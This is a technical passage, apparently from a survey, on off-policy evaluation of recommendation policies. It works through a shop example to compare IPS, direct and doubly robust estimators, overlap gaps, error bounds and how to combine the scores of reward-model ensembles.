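IPS counts missing rewards as zero, so whether its estimate is cautious depends on the reward scale. Suppose the shop scores a click as 0 and an ignored impression as −1, which doesn't change which policy is better. The live policy now earns −0.895 and the candidate's true value is −0.944. IPS estimates the candidate at −0.08 because it counts the 9,000 unknown responses as clicks. The candidate, which looked much worse than the live policy on the old scale, now looks far better. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that choosing the policy with the highest IPS estimate can lose as much reward as the whole reward range multiplied by the largest blind-spot share among the candidates,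 however much data there is.

It is more honest to report a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), by Khan, Saveski and Ugander, computes the lowest and highest policy values consistent with the log and a stated assumption, since the data cannot settle what happens where overlap is missing. If the only assumption is that click rates lie between 0 and 1, the niche candidate's value is between 0.02 and 0.92. The shop can still calculate that the candidate beats the live policy only if more than 9.4% of the other users would click, and someone who knows the item may be able to judge whether that is likely.

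Narrower ranges need stronger assumptions, for example that similar users respond similarly. If the shop assumed that being a fan changes any item's click rate by at most 5 percentage points, the range would be 0.155 to 0.245. This range excludes the true value because the assumption is false, yet it makes the policy look like a safe improvement.

The shop could also change the candidate by forbidding choices that the logging policy never makes, which is one remedy that Sachdeva and colleagues study. The restricted policy shows the niche item to all fans and the popular item to everyone else. The direct method, IPS and the doubly robust estimator all estimate its value at 0.110, which is correct and slightly better than the live policy. But a shop that only launches restricted policies never learns whether other people would like the niche item.

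### Where the correction works

We can learn that only if the live policy shows the item to some of them. Suppose it also shows the niche item to a random tenth of the other users, which adds 900 niche impressions and 36 clicks to the log. Those users would have clicked the popular item 90 times, so the experiment results in 54 fewer clicks.

Suppose the team then trains the same kind of model on a similar log. The model still has a single click rate for each item, and the rate for the niche item is now 136 clicks in 1,400 impressions, or 9.7%. The direct method gives the candidate a score of 0.097, which is still far too high and close to the live policy's new value of 0.0996. The doubly robust correction uses the model's errors in each group.

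| User | Niche impressions | Predicted clicks | Actual clicks | Error | Weight | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 500 | 48.6 | 100 | +51.4 | 2 | +102.9 |
| Other | 900 | 87.4 | 36 | −51.4 | 10 | −514.3 |

The weighted errors add up to −411.4 clicks. Dividing by 10,000 requests gives −0.041, and adding that to 0.097 gives 0.056, the true value. The model is as crude as before, but the log now contains some of the responses the candidate depends on.

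Dudík, Langford and Li show why this works in general. Let $\Delta$ be the model's error for what the candidate would show, and let $\delta = 1 - p/\hat p$, where $p$ is the true propensity of the candidate's choice and $\hat p$ is the propensity that the evaluator uses. The average errors of the two methods are then

$$\text{direct method: } E[\Delta] \qquad\qquad \text{doubly robust: } E[\Delta\,\delta]$$

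If the recorded propensities are correct, $\delta$ is zero and the model's errors do not matter on average. If the propensities and the model's predictions are both slightly wrong, their errors multiply, so a prediction error of 0.10 with a $\delta$ of 0.1 leaves an error of only 0.01. This is why the method is called doubly robust. But where the logging policy never makes the candidate policy's choice, $p$ is zero, so $\delta$ is 1 whatever propensity the evaluator assumes, and all of the model's error remains.

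They also tested the estimators on nine standard classification datasets, in which every example has a known correct label. To hide most of this information, they picked a label at random for each example and revealed only whether it was right. The policy was a classifier, and they estimated its error rate from these partial records. The direct method, with a simple linear model, was off by 0.06 to 0.28 on average, depending on the dataset. The doubly robust and IPS estimates were both off by at most 0.007 on average.

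The doubly robust estimator has lower variance than IPS, and its typical error was lower on seven of the nine datasets. On the smallest dataset, however, its typical error was 0.142, compared with 0.147 for the direct method, so removing the bias barely reduced the error. The test also favoured both IPS and the doubly robust estimator, because every label was equally likely to be logged and no dataset had more than 26 labels.

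In the shop with 900 exploratory impressions, the doubly robust estimator has no real advantage over IPS. Both give 0.056 on average, with a standard error of about 0.006. Nearly all of that noise comes from whether a particular user clicks, which even a perfect reward model can't predict. The doubly robust estimator helps more when the reward model explains much of the variation in rewards, which is unusual for clicks.

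The reward model must also be trained on different rows from those used to correct it. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) assume this in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* and suggest splitting the log in two. If a flexible model has memorised the responses in the rows used for the correction, its errors there are close to zero, so the correction almost vanishes even if the model is badly wrong about everything else.

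### Borrowing evidence and penalising its absence

Most large systems choose items in two stages. A *candidate generator* cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist, and a ranking policy picks from it. A new generator can offer items that the old one never did, so it creates blind spots even if the ranking policy picks at random.

Wang and colleagues at Amazon try to fill these blind spots with evidence about similar items. They group the items into clusters that each contain at least one logged item, then use the model's errors on the logged items to correct its predictions for the new ones. The correction works even when the model is wrong about both items, as long as the errors match, such as when it overestimates a new umbrella and a logged one by the same amount.

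In a test of the method on ZOZOTOWN's main campaign, every event that involved 40 of the 80 items was deleted. The rest of the random policy's log was then used to estimate the value of the Thompson sampling policy, which could show all 80. The ordinary doubly robust estimator had a typical error of 0.13 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference between the two policies' click rates. Borrowing information from similar items cut the typical error to 0.07 points. Most of the improvement came from lower variance, which fell by 97%, while the squared bias caused by the missing items fell by only about a third.

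*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) also studies two-stage systems but penalises candidates that the log supports poorly. The evaluator computes a doubly robust estimate and subtracts $\lambda$ times the candidate's *support burden*, the average squared IPS weight. In the shop that explores, showing the niche item to everyone has a burden of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. Showing it only to fans has a burden of 1.2. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the first policy's doubly robust estimate would have to be more than 0.008 higher than the second's for it to win.

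If values and burdens are known exactly, the policy that wins after the penalty is worse than the truly best one by at most $\lambda$ times the best one's burden. But the evaluator has to choose $\lambda$, which data cannot determine. The burden is also undefined for true blind spots, because computing it would mean dividing by zero. Chapagain's theory assumes there are none, and the method reports the share of choices that fall in them as a separate warning. The evidence so far comes from simulations and a partly synthetic version of MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. Chapagain claims only that the method helps when high estimated value and good support conflict.

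### Training the model for the candidates

These corrections leave the reward model unchanged. *Beyond IPS* instead trains it with more weight on the logged events that resemble the candidate policies' choices.

Malmir and colleagues get these weights from the same classifier they used for their IPS weights, which predicts which policy an impression came from. They train it on the logged impressions and on the candidates' replayed choices for the same requests. If the classifier gives an impression a 60% chance of coming from candidate A and a 20% chance of coming from the live policy, candidate A would produce it about three times as often as the live policy, so the impression's weight for that candidate is 3. Its final weight is the average of its weights for all the candidates, with a cap so that a few rows cannot dominate. They train a single reward model with these final weights and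 use it to score every candidate by the direct method. They call this *mixture weighting* because the target is a mixture of all the candidates' choices.

In the shop with 900 exploratory impressions, niche impressions from fans would have a weight of 2 and those from other users a weight of 10. The model that gives each item a single click rate would then learn (2 × 100 + 10 × 36) / (2 × 500 + 10 × 900) = 0.056 for the niche item. It still doesn't distinguish fans from other users, but its errors now cancel over the users the candidate would serve, so the direct method's estimate is correct. In the original log, all niche impressions come from fans, so weighting them more heavily leaves the prediction at 0.20.

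This also suggests that weighting should matter less when the model is more flexible. A model that could learn separate rates for fans and others would have found 20% and 4% without weights. *A Simulation Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation of Ranking Models*, an earlier simulation study at Meta by Qiao, Malmir and colleagues, found that weighting the training rows hardly changed the direct method's error but improved the doubly robust estimate. That simulation included advertisements but no users, so the model had less to get wrong.

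### How large the error can be

Malmir and colleagues prove a limit on the direct method's error. For rewards between 0 and 1, with high probability and for every candidate $j$ at once,

$$|\hat V_j - V_j| \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathcal{E}_j}_{\text{overlap}} + \underbrace{\mu_j}_{\text{cold start}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2m}}}_{\text{replay}}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $m$ is the number of replayed requests, and $\delta$ here is the accepted risk that those requests are unrepresentative.

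The replay term accounts for the error that comes from which requests the evaluator happened to use. With five candidates, a million requests and a 5% risk, it is 0.0016, which is about a third of a 0.5% click rate.

The cold-start term is the share of a candidate's impressions that the live policy rarely or never produces. Suppose we pool equal numbers of impressions from the live policy and each candidate. An impression is a cold start if the probability that it came from the live policy is below some threshold, such as 0.1. The bound assumes that the model could be completely wrong about these impressions, so if they make up 30% of a candidate's impressions, this term alone allows an error of 0.3.

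The overlap term is the model's error on the rest of the candidate's impressions, which have reasonable support. Better models, more data and more accurate weights shrink this term, and more requests shrink the replay term. The cold-start term remains no matter how large the log gets.

Lowering the threshold reduces the cold-start term. In the shop that explores, a niche impression for a non-fan has a 9% chance of having come from the live policy, so it counts as a cold start at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.05. But lowering the threshold can also raise one of the team's two limits on the overlap term. That limit is the model's average error on well-supported logged impressions divided by the threshold, so halving the threshold can double it.

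A second result bounds the *regret*, which is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the one with the highest score. The regret is at most twice the largest error in any candidate's score. Suppose every score is within 0.01 of the true value, and the best policy is worth 0.11. That policy could score as low as 0.10. A policy worth 0.09 could also score 0.10 and be chosen in the tie, for a regret of 0.02. A policy worth less than 0.09 would score below 0.10, so it could not be chosen. The bound holds for any scoring method, but the regret can be smaller. If all the errors are equal and in the same direction, the ranking is correct and the regret is zero.

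The team derives a rule from these two results for when to trust the offline choice. With enough data, only the cold-start term is left, so the evaluator doubles the largest cold-start share among the candidates and compares the result with the loss the company would accept. If the doubled share is larger, the candidates go to an A/B test.

The rule looks far too strict to use as it stands. In the team's simulation, candidates with good overlap had an average cold-start share of about 12%, so the rule would allow an offline choice only if the company could tolerate losing 0.24 in click rate. The average loss from using the ordinary direct method on those candidates was 0.0003. The gap arises because the bound covers the case where a model is completely wrong on every cold start, and the simulated models were more accurate than that. The team describes the rule as a result for very large samples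 and leaves its performance on live traffic to future work.

### The simulation and the production test

The simulation had 10,000 users and 1,000 advertisements. A formula, which the estimators could not use, set each user's probability of responding to each advertisement, so the team could compute every policy's true value. The live policy picked one of ten random advertisements for each request and logged 70,000 impressions. Each trial compared up to six candidate policies with true values of roughly 95% to 120% of the live policy's. The team ran 50 random seeds at each of seven levels of overlap.

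The table compares the simulation with the production test. It gives the share of trials or subsamples in which each method picked the best candidate, and the average error in the estimated values. In the production test, choosing at random among the five candidates would pick the best one in 20% of the subsamples.

| Method | Best pick, simulation, low overlap | Value error, simulation, low overlap | Best pick, simulation, high overlap | Best pick, production | Value error, production |
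|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS with estimated weights | 60% | 7.6% | 71% | 24% | 4.1% |
| Direct method, unweighted | 67% | 7.2% | 96% | 36% | 14.1% |
| Direct method, mixture-weighted | 81% | 2.7% | 98% | 40% | 11.6% |
| Direct method, separate model per candidate | 75% | 3.6% | 90% | 24% | 12.4% |
| Doubly robust, unweighted model | 82% | 2.6% | 100% | 38% | 1.9% |
| Doubly robust, mixture-weighted model | 90% | 1.7% | 99% | 44% | 2.0% |

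In the simulation, weighting helped most where overlap was low, and adding the doubly robust correction improved results further. With good overlap, the ordinary direct method was already right 96% of the time, so there was little to improve.

The simulated log records each user's exact probability of responding, while a real log records only whether the user clicked. Real clicks would add noise to every method, and IPS and the doubly robust correction would multiply that noise by their weights. The advantage of the doubly robust estimates could therefore be smaller in practice.

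The weights also depend on the classifier. In another test, the team removed all the advertisements' features from the classifier's inputs, so it could no longer distinguish the policies and every row got the same weight. Across all levels of overlap, the success rate of the weighted doubly robust method fell from 94% to 84%. Yet the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted rows that would carry as much information as the weighted ones, rose from 59% to 100% of the log. A low effective sample size is the usual warning sign of poor overlap, but a high one can mean either that the candidates resemble the live policy or that the classifier lacks the information to distinguish them.

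The production results favour the same methods, but the evidence is much weaker. The success rates of 36%, 40% and 44% correspond to 18, 20 and 22 of the 50 subsamples, which are not independent tests because they all come from one experiment with the same five candidates. The mixture-weighted model scored its top candidate only 0.15% above the runner-up on average, with an interval from −0.31% to 0.60%, and the two swapped places in 24 of the 50 subsamples. The team concludes that these candidates should go to a live test, which seems right.

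The production results for individual policies also help explain why IPS estimated the values more accurately than the direct method but was worse at choosing between policies. IPS's errors were uneven, at about 1.9% for two candidates and about 7% for the other three. The direct method's errors were much larger but nearly the same for every policy, and an error shared by all candidates does not change their order. The doubly robust estimates had errors of 2% to 3% for all five, because the correction removes a shared error that is visible in the log. In the work that preceded this paper, Radwan and colleagues had already judged reward models mainly by how even their errors were across candidates, since their aim was to rank policies correctly.

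Uneven errors may also explain why the separate models did poorly, picking the best production candidate in only 24% of subsamples. Malmir and colleagues trained one reward model for each candidate, with weights for that candidate alone, and used it to score only that candidate. Each score therefore came from a different model with its own errors, so differences between the models affected the comparison between candidates. An ensemble also uses several reward models, but every model scores every candidate and the evaluator combines their predictions. Malmir and colleagues did not test that, so their result is not evidence against ensembles.

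## What does an ensemble add to a single reward model?

An evaluator with five reward models can run the direct method with each one and get five scores for each candidate policy. The average is usually more accurate than a score from any one model, and the spread shows where the log is consistent with different predictions. Both benefits depend on the models making different mistakes, but models trained on the same log tend to make many of the same mistakes.

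### Noise and ignorance

A reward model's click predictions can be uncertain because users are unpredictable. Even an evaluator who knew that a coat's click rate was exactly 10% could not say whether the next visitor would click. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. The model's estimate of the click rate may also be wrong, and uncertainty about the rate itself is called *epistemic* uncertainty. More data or a better model reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

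A policy's value is an average over many visits, so randomness in individual users' clicks hardly affects it. Over a million visits at a true click rate of 10%, chance typically moves the average by 0.0003. If the reward model predicts 12%, its estimate of the policy's value is too high by 0.02, however many visits there are.

A single prediction of 10% doesn't show how much the model knows. Suppose that for a coat both members of a two-model ensemble predict 10%, while for an umbrella one predicts 2% and the other 18%. The average is 10% for both products. The variance of a click splits into two parts:

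$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average of all $M$ predictions. The total is 0.09 for both products. For the coat, all of it is noise, but for the umbrella 0.0064 comes from disagreement, which corresponds to a spread of 8 percentage points. Many methods treat the disagreement term as a measure of ignorance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that it leaves out a large part.

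### Why equally good models can differ

Suppose a shop's live policy shows discounted coats only to returning customers and full-price coats only to new ones. Returning customers click 6% of the time and new ones 4%. One reward model predicts clicks from the discount alone, and another predicts them from the type of customer alone. Both fit the log perfectly and pass every calibration check on it. If a candidate policy offers discounted coats to new customers, the first model predicts a 6% click rate and the second predicts 4%, and the log has no evidence that favours either prediction.

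A neural network usually has far more adjustable weights than the log can determine, so many settings of those weights fit the log about equally well. The setting that training reaches depends partly on the random starting weights and the order of the rows, but training also systematically favors some settings over others. If the discount is the easier feature to learn from, five networks with different starting weights may all rely on it and predict 6%. They would then agree because of their common design, even though the log contains no evidence about new customers and discounts.

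### Ways to make the members differ

The standard method is the *deep ensemble*, a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), this is also the simplest reward-model ensemble for language models, and some teams resample each member's data as well. The table lists these and other options.

| What differs | What disagreement can reveal | What the members still share |
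|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Predictions that depend on how training happened to go | The log, the features and the design |
| Resampled users | Predictions that rest on a few people | The live policy's choices and the design |
| Data stream, such as ordinary or randomized traffic | Exposure bias in the ordinary traffic | The features and the design |
| Time window | Tastes, or live policies, that changed | Errors that held throughout |
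| Architecture, such as item-level or slate-level | Errors from one model's assumptions | The log and its gaps |
| Pretraining | Errors inherited from one pretrained model | The log used for the final training |

To resample users, a team draws as many users as the log contains, at random and with replacement. Some users appear two or three times, and about 37% do not appear at all. Each ensemble member trains on its own draw. This is the *bootstrap*, which imitates collecting the log again. The team should draw users rather than single rows, because one person's visits resemble each other. With single rows, nearly every active user would appear in every member's data, and the members would agree too much.

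In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured how much seeds and resampling each contribute to disagreement among networks, using three image datasets and one of news articles. For most of the datasets, they made ten resampled versions of the training data and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. They resampled by giving every example a random weight, because they expected networks to fit poorly if examples were left out entirely. The disagreement due to resampling was between 0.21 and 0.55 times the disagreement due to seeds, so a seeds-only ensemble would miss roughly a sixth to a third of the combined disagreement.

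None of those datasets came from a recommender system. In a shop's log, an item may have only a dozen clicks, and its predicted rate could depend heavily on which users the bootstrap draws, so resampling may matter more there. Including it takes little extra work, because each of the five members can have its own seed and its own resampled users. The team then cannot separate the effect of the seed from the effect of resampling, but it rarely needs to.

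Resampling the logs adds no data about recommendations the live policy never made. To find errors in predictions about those recommendations, the ensemble needs members with different data or different assumptions. For example, one member might be trained on a small stream of randomized traffic, which includes umbrellas shown to people the live policy would not have shown them to. A slate-level member may predict that two near-identical coats on one page will share their clicks, while an item-level member counts those clicks twice. The evaluator can often work out why members like these disagree, which is hard when they differ only by random seed.

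Training the models on different time windows requires more care. A model trained on July data and one trained on November data will disagree about umbrellas because demand changed, and each may have been right for its own month. The average of their predictions fits neither month. Their disagreement is still useful if the company does not know which period the next launch will resemble.

Members can also be less independent than they look. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately. According to their fitted curve, models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement of fully independent models. Extrapolating to models that share the first 90% of training gives a loss of about 82%. Among independent models,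 changing both the data order and the starting weights produced only about 4% more disagreement than changing the starting weights alone.

Recommender teams often build several models on one pretrained representation of users and items, and the same loss may well occur there. Models can also share errors through their input features. ByteDance's slate-level reward model in *OneTrans-GSR* takes the score from an earlier ranking stage as an input. Five models with that input could all repeat the ranking stage's mistakes.

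A team could instead train its models to disagree by penalising agreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their language models. Disagreement rose, but each model became less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit of averaging.

### Does disagreement track error?

Deep ensembles have generally performed well when the data change. According to Jain and Bates, two large studies from 2019 and 2020 found that the ensembles' predicted probabilities stayed well calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. In experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the spread among language models could be several times higher on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text. An evaluator would want reward models to behave like this when a policy makes unfamiliar recommendations.

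Jiménez and colleagues show that the networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. They trained ten networks to fit a curve that oscillated quickly in one region, where the data had almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, and their estimates of the noise in the data included the resulting errors. To measure how much predictions really vary, the researchers then trained 200 networks, using ten seeds on each of 20 fresh datasets. The ten-network ensemble had captured only the variation due to seeds, and bootstrap ensembles also underestimated the total variation.

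Disagreement between ensemble members shrinks as the models grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a wide network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so most of the disagreement averages out within it. If so, low disagreement among large models needn't mean that their answers are right. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues are more optimistic. In their public model families, a tenfold increase in size cut disagreement by about 24 to 37%, while the error that remained after pooling the members fell by an estimated 42 to 53%, so disagreement would make up a growing share of the total error. The estimate for the remaining error depends on how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly.

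Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on recommendation data in *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?*. They trained five kinds of recommender on six public datasets, including film ratings, book ratings and job listings. For each pairing of recommender and dataset, they used five networks with different starting weights to compute a mean and variance for each item's score. From these, they calculated how likely the system was to produce its top list in exactly that order, and treated an unlikely order as a sign of uncertainty. They then checked whether users with more uncertain lists also got worse ones, judged by how high each list ranked an item the user chose next.

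Certainty correlated weakly with quality. The correlation averaged 0.172 across the 30 combinations, with a range of 0.010 to 0.330. At the average, uncertainty accounted for about 3% of the variation in quality. When two users' lists differed clearly in uncertainty, the more certain list was better 63.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Using the training loss, which requires no ensemble, identified the better list 62.1% of the time. The sum of the individual items' variances, which is closer to what many teams would try first, had no significant correlation with quality.

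The correlation may be weak partly because of how the models were trained. Most learned from a pairwise loss, which fixes only the differences between scores, so networks with different seeds can put equally good predictions on different scales. A calibrated reward model would avoid this problem. The test also compared ranking accuracy across users within one log, whereas an evaluator needs to know whether disagreement predicts the error in a new policy's estimated value. The correlation could be higher or lower in that setting, because users' individual errors partly cancel and the recommendations are unfamiliar.

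Two methods that need fewer computing resources did slightly better in the same test. One runs a single network 50 times, switching off a random part of the user's representation each time, and reached a correlation of 0.198. The other adds a final layer that outputs a variance along with each score, and reached 0.222. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that deep ensembles are often criticized for how much memory they use, so there is interest in replacing them. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) draws repeated samples from one generative model of the log instead of training several. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) trains a click model to output a distribution over click probabilities, whereas existing click models output a single number. These methods use fewer resources, but each relies on one model, so they cannot reveal errors by comparing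 that model with another that has different data or assumptions.

### What averaging removes

How much an ensemble helps depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. Let $e_m$ be the error in member $m$'s score for a policy, meaning the score minus the true value. Assume that every error has standard deviation $s$ and that every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error contains $M$ terms of size $s^2$, one for each member, and $M(M-1)$ terms of size $\rho s^2$, one for each ordered pair:

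$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{M s^2 + M(M-1)\rho s^2}{M^2} = s^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right]$$

Suppose each member is typically off by $s = 0.02$ and the correlation between members' errors is $\rho = 0.5$. Averaging five members reduces the typical error from 0.020 to about 0.0155, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.0148. Adding more members can't bring it below 0.0141, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part of the error variance, $s^2\rho$.

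The disagreement contains only the part that averaging can remove. To see this, write each error as $e_m = c + u_m$, where $c$ is an error common to all members, with variance $\rho s^2$, and $u_m$ is the member's own error, with variance $(1-\rho)s^2$. Subtracting one member's score from another's cancels both the true value and $c$. The expected variance between members is therefore

$$E\left[\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(e_m-\bar e)^2\right] = s^2(1-\rho)$$

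Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ matters in small ensembles. With five members, dividing by $M$ makes the variance estimate a fifth too low on average.

In the next table, $s$ is 0.02, $M$ is 5, and the correlation varies. The last column is the spread divided by $\sqrt{5}$, the usual formula for the standard error of an average.

| Correlation | Typical error of the average | Spread between members | Spread divided by √5 |
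|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0089 | 0.0200 | 0.0089 |
| 0.5 | 0.0155 | 0.0141 | 0.0063 |
| 0.9 | 0.0192 | 0.0063 | 0.0028 |
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the members agree more and their average becomes less accurate. The usual standard error is correct only in the top row. At a correlation of 0.9, it understates the typical error almost sevenfold. Five copies of the model in the niche-item example, each with a single click rate per item, would all score the candidate at 0.20, so they would show no disagreement despite a shared error of 0.144.

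The evaluator cannot estimate $\rho$ from the scores alone, because the error the members share cancels out of every comparison between them. Estimating it takes outside evidence, such as policies whose true value is known. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an estimate of ignorance as a lower bound and checking for bias separately.

### Rules for combining the scores

The evaluator can combine the ensemble's members in several ways, and the choice can determine which policy ranks first. Suppose five members estimate clicks per 1,000 impressions for a live policy and two candidates. Candidate A changes most of the page, while candidate B makes small changes. Members 1 to 4 were trained on ordinary traffic and member 5 on randomized traffic.

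| Policy | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 50 | 54 | 47 | 52 | 47 | 50 | 3.1 |
| A | 62 | 66 | 61 | 63 | 43 | 59 | 9.1 |
| B | 54 | 59 | 50 | 56 | 51 | 54 | 3.7 |

A common cautious rule subtracts $\kappa$ times the spread from the mean, where the company chooses $\kappa$. Here are the results for this rule with $\kappa = 1$ and for four other rules.

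| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59 | 54 | A |
| Median | 62 | 54 | A |
| Minimum | 43 | 50 | B |
| Mean minus spread | 49.9 | 50.3 | B |
| Vote between A and B | 4 members | 1 member | A |

The median ignores how far member 5 is from the rest. This protects the evaluator from a broken model, but it can also discount the only member trained on relevant data. In this example, member 5 may be the most accurate, since randomized traffic includes more of the recommendations that A would make. A vote has the same weakness and also ignores the size of each predicted gain, so four members that score one policy slightly higher can outvote a member that predicts a large loss from it.

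The minimum is the score from the most pessimistic member. It tends to fall as the ensemble grows, even if the new members score no lower on average than the old ones. For independent, normally distributed scores, the lowest of five averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten averages 1.54. Two teams that use the minimum with ensembles of different sizes therefore apply different degrees of caution.

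Subtracting a multiple $\kappa$ of the spread makes the degree of caution explicit. In the example, the choice switches from A to B when $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.91. Statistics alone can't determine the right $\kappa$, because it depends on how much harm a bad launch would do. If the winner goes to an A/B test, a mistake wastes a test slot and exposes some users to a worse policy for a while, so a small $\kappa$ or the plain mean seems reasonable. A company that launches without a test has more reason for caution. The drawback of subtracting the spread is that it favors policies that resemble the live one, since the models disagree more about unfamiliar recommendations, even good ones.

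A cautious evaluator can also get very different results by taking the ensemble's minimum for each recommendation rather than for the whole policy. Suppose one member predicts a click rate of 2% for half the users and 8% for the other half, and another member predicts the reverse. Both members' policy scores are 5%, so the minimum of the two scores is 5%. Taking the minimum for every recommendation and then averaging gives 2%, which is far too pessimistic as an estimate of policy value because the members' errors cancel over users. Disagreement about individual recommendations still helps locate users or items that need more data.

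Methods that train policies usually apply the penalty at every step. *MOBODY* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method, trains seven models of how the environment changes and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from each predicted reward. This steers the policy away from individual actions the models disagree about, which is a different task from estimating the average value of a finished policy.

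### Comparing policies within each member

Member 2 gives high scores to everything and member 3 gives low ones. These offsets contribute to candidate B's spread of 3.7, which makes its advantage over the live policy look doubtful because the mean scores are only 4 clicks apart. Subtracting the live policy's score from candidate B's within each member removes the offsets.

| Gain over live policy | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean | Spread |
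|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 14 | 11 | −4 | 9 | 7.3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.7 |

Every member of the ensemble predicts that B will gain between 3 and 5 clicks. If the evaluator treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, the spread of the difference would be 4.8, larger than the gain.

Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, develop this idea for IPS estimators, where the variation comes from the log. The variance of a difference between two estimates is

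$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_B - \hat V_L) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat V_B) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat V_L) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat V_B, \hat V_L)$$

where $L$ is the live policy. The difference is more precise than the estimate of B alone if the variance of the live policy's estimate is less than twice the covariance. In the example, that variance is 9.5 and twice the covariance is 22.5, so the condition holds easily.

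In simulations, estimating the difference directly detected real differences more often than checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlapped. In a 14-day A/B test on a large short-video platform, a policy trained on the estimated difference raised the platform's learned reward by 0.14 to 0.32%. In a separate test, a policy trained on the ordinary estimate raised it by 0.04 to 0.27%. The two ranges overlap and come from different tests with different numbers of users, so they don't show that one training method is better.

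Pairing can also change the decision. With $\kappa$ at 0.8, the cautious rule favors A when applied to the raw scores (51.7 against 51.1 for B) but favors B when applied to the gains (3.4 against 3.1 for A). The company wants to know whether to replace the live policy, so it should apply the rule to the gains. This requires every member to score every policy. Training a separate model for each candidate, as Malmir and colleagues tried, loses the cancellation.

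### Adding the error from sampling users

The members all score the same stored requests, so their disagreement does not include the luck of which users made those requests. Resampling can add it:

1. Draw users at random, with replacement, from those in the stored requests, and keep all the requests of each user drawn.
2. Pick one member at random and compute its predicted gain over the live policy on those requests.
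3. Repeat this a thousand times or more and examine the spread of the gains.

The resulting spread combines the variation from resampling users with the differences between ensemble members. If resampling users alone changes B's gain by about 1 click and the members differ by 0.7, the combined spread is about $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.7^2} = 1.2$ clicks.

Resampling the stored requests accounts for variation in which users made requests, but not for noise in the clicks that the models learned from. Those clicks were used in training, and the models only make predictions for the stored requests. If a few lucky clicks raised an umbrella's predicted click rate, resampling the requests will not lower it. Only ensemble members trained on resampled users can reveal that error, so both the training data and the evaluation requests need resampling.

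### What agreement means

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would include the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The range of an ensemble's scores doesn't have this guarantee, because the members are not independent experiments and their errors may not average to zero.

Suppose a candidate policy is exactly as good as the live one, and each of five members has an even chance of scoring it higher or lower. If the members' errors were independent, all five would score the candidate higher one time in 32, or about 3%. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, this happens one time in six. Each error can then be modelled as the member's own random draw minus a draw common to all five, with all six draws independent and from the same normal distribution. All five errors are positive when the common draw is the lowest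 of the six, which has a probability of one sixth. Agreement among five correlated members is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones, and a bias shared by all five would make unanimity even more common.

Disagreement between members supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. Candidate A's predicted gains range from −4 to 14 clicks, a spread of 18, so at least one member must be wrong by 9 or more, though the evaluator can't tell which. Candidate B's narrow range could mean that the members are right or that they share an error. They might share one if B's changes involve items for which every model relies on the same misleading feature.

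High disagreement among the models is a good reason to collect data or run a live test. Low disagreement is more convincing when the models differ in training data and design, and when the candidate policy stays close to the logged data.

### Combining different kinds of estimator

An ensemble combines models that all do the same job. An evaluator can instead combine methods such as IPS and the doubly robust estimator, whose errors behave differently. Jeunen's *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* does this with a classical formula for averaging correlated measurements. If $\hat{\mathbf V}$ is the list of estimates and $\Sigma$ contains their variances and covariances, the combined estimate is

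$$\hat V = \mathbf w^\top \hat{\mathbf V}, \qquad \mathbf w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. The weights add up to 1 and give the lowest possible variance. They can be negative. For two estimates with standard errors of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, and the combined standard error is 0.89. If the noisier estimate comes out higher, both are probably too high, so the formula moves the answer below either of them.

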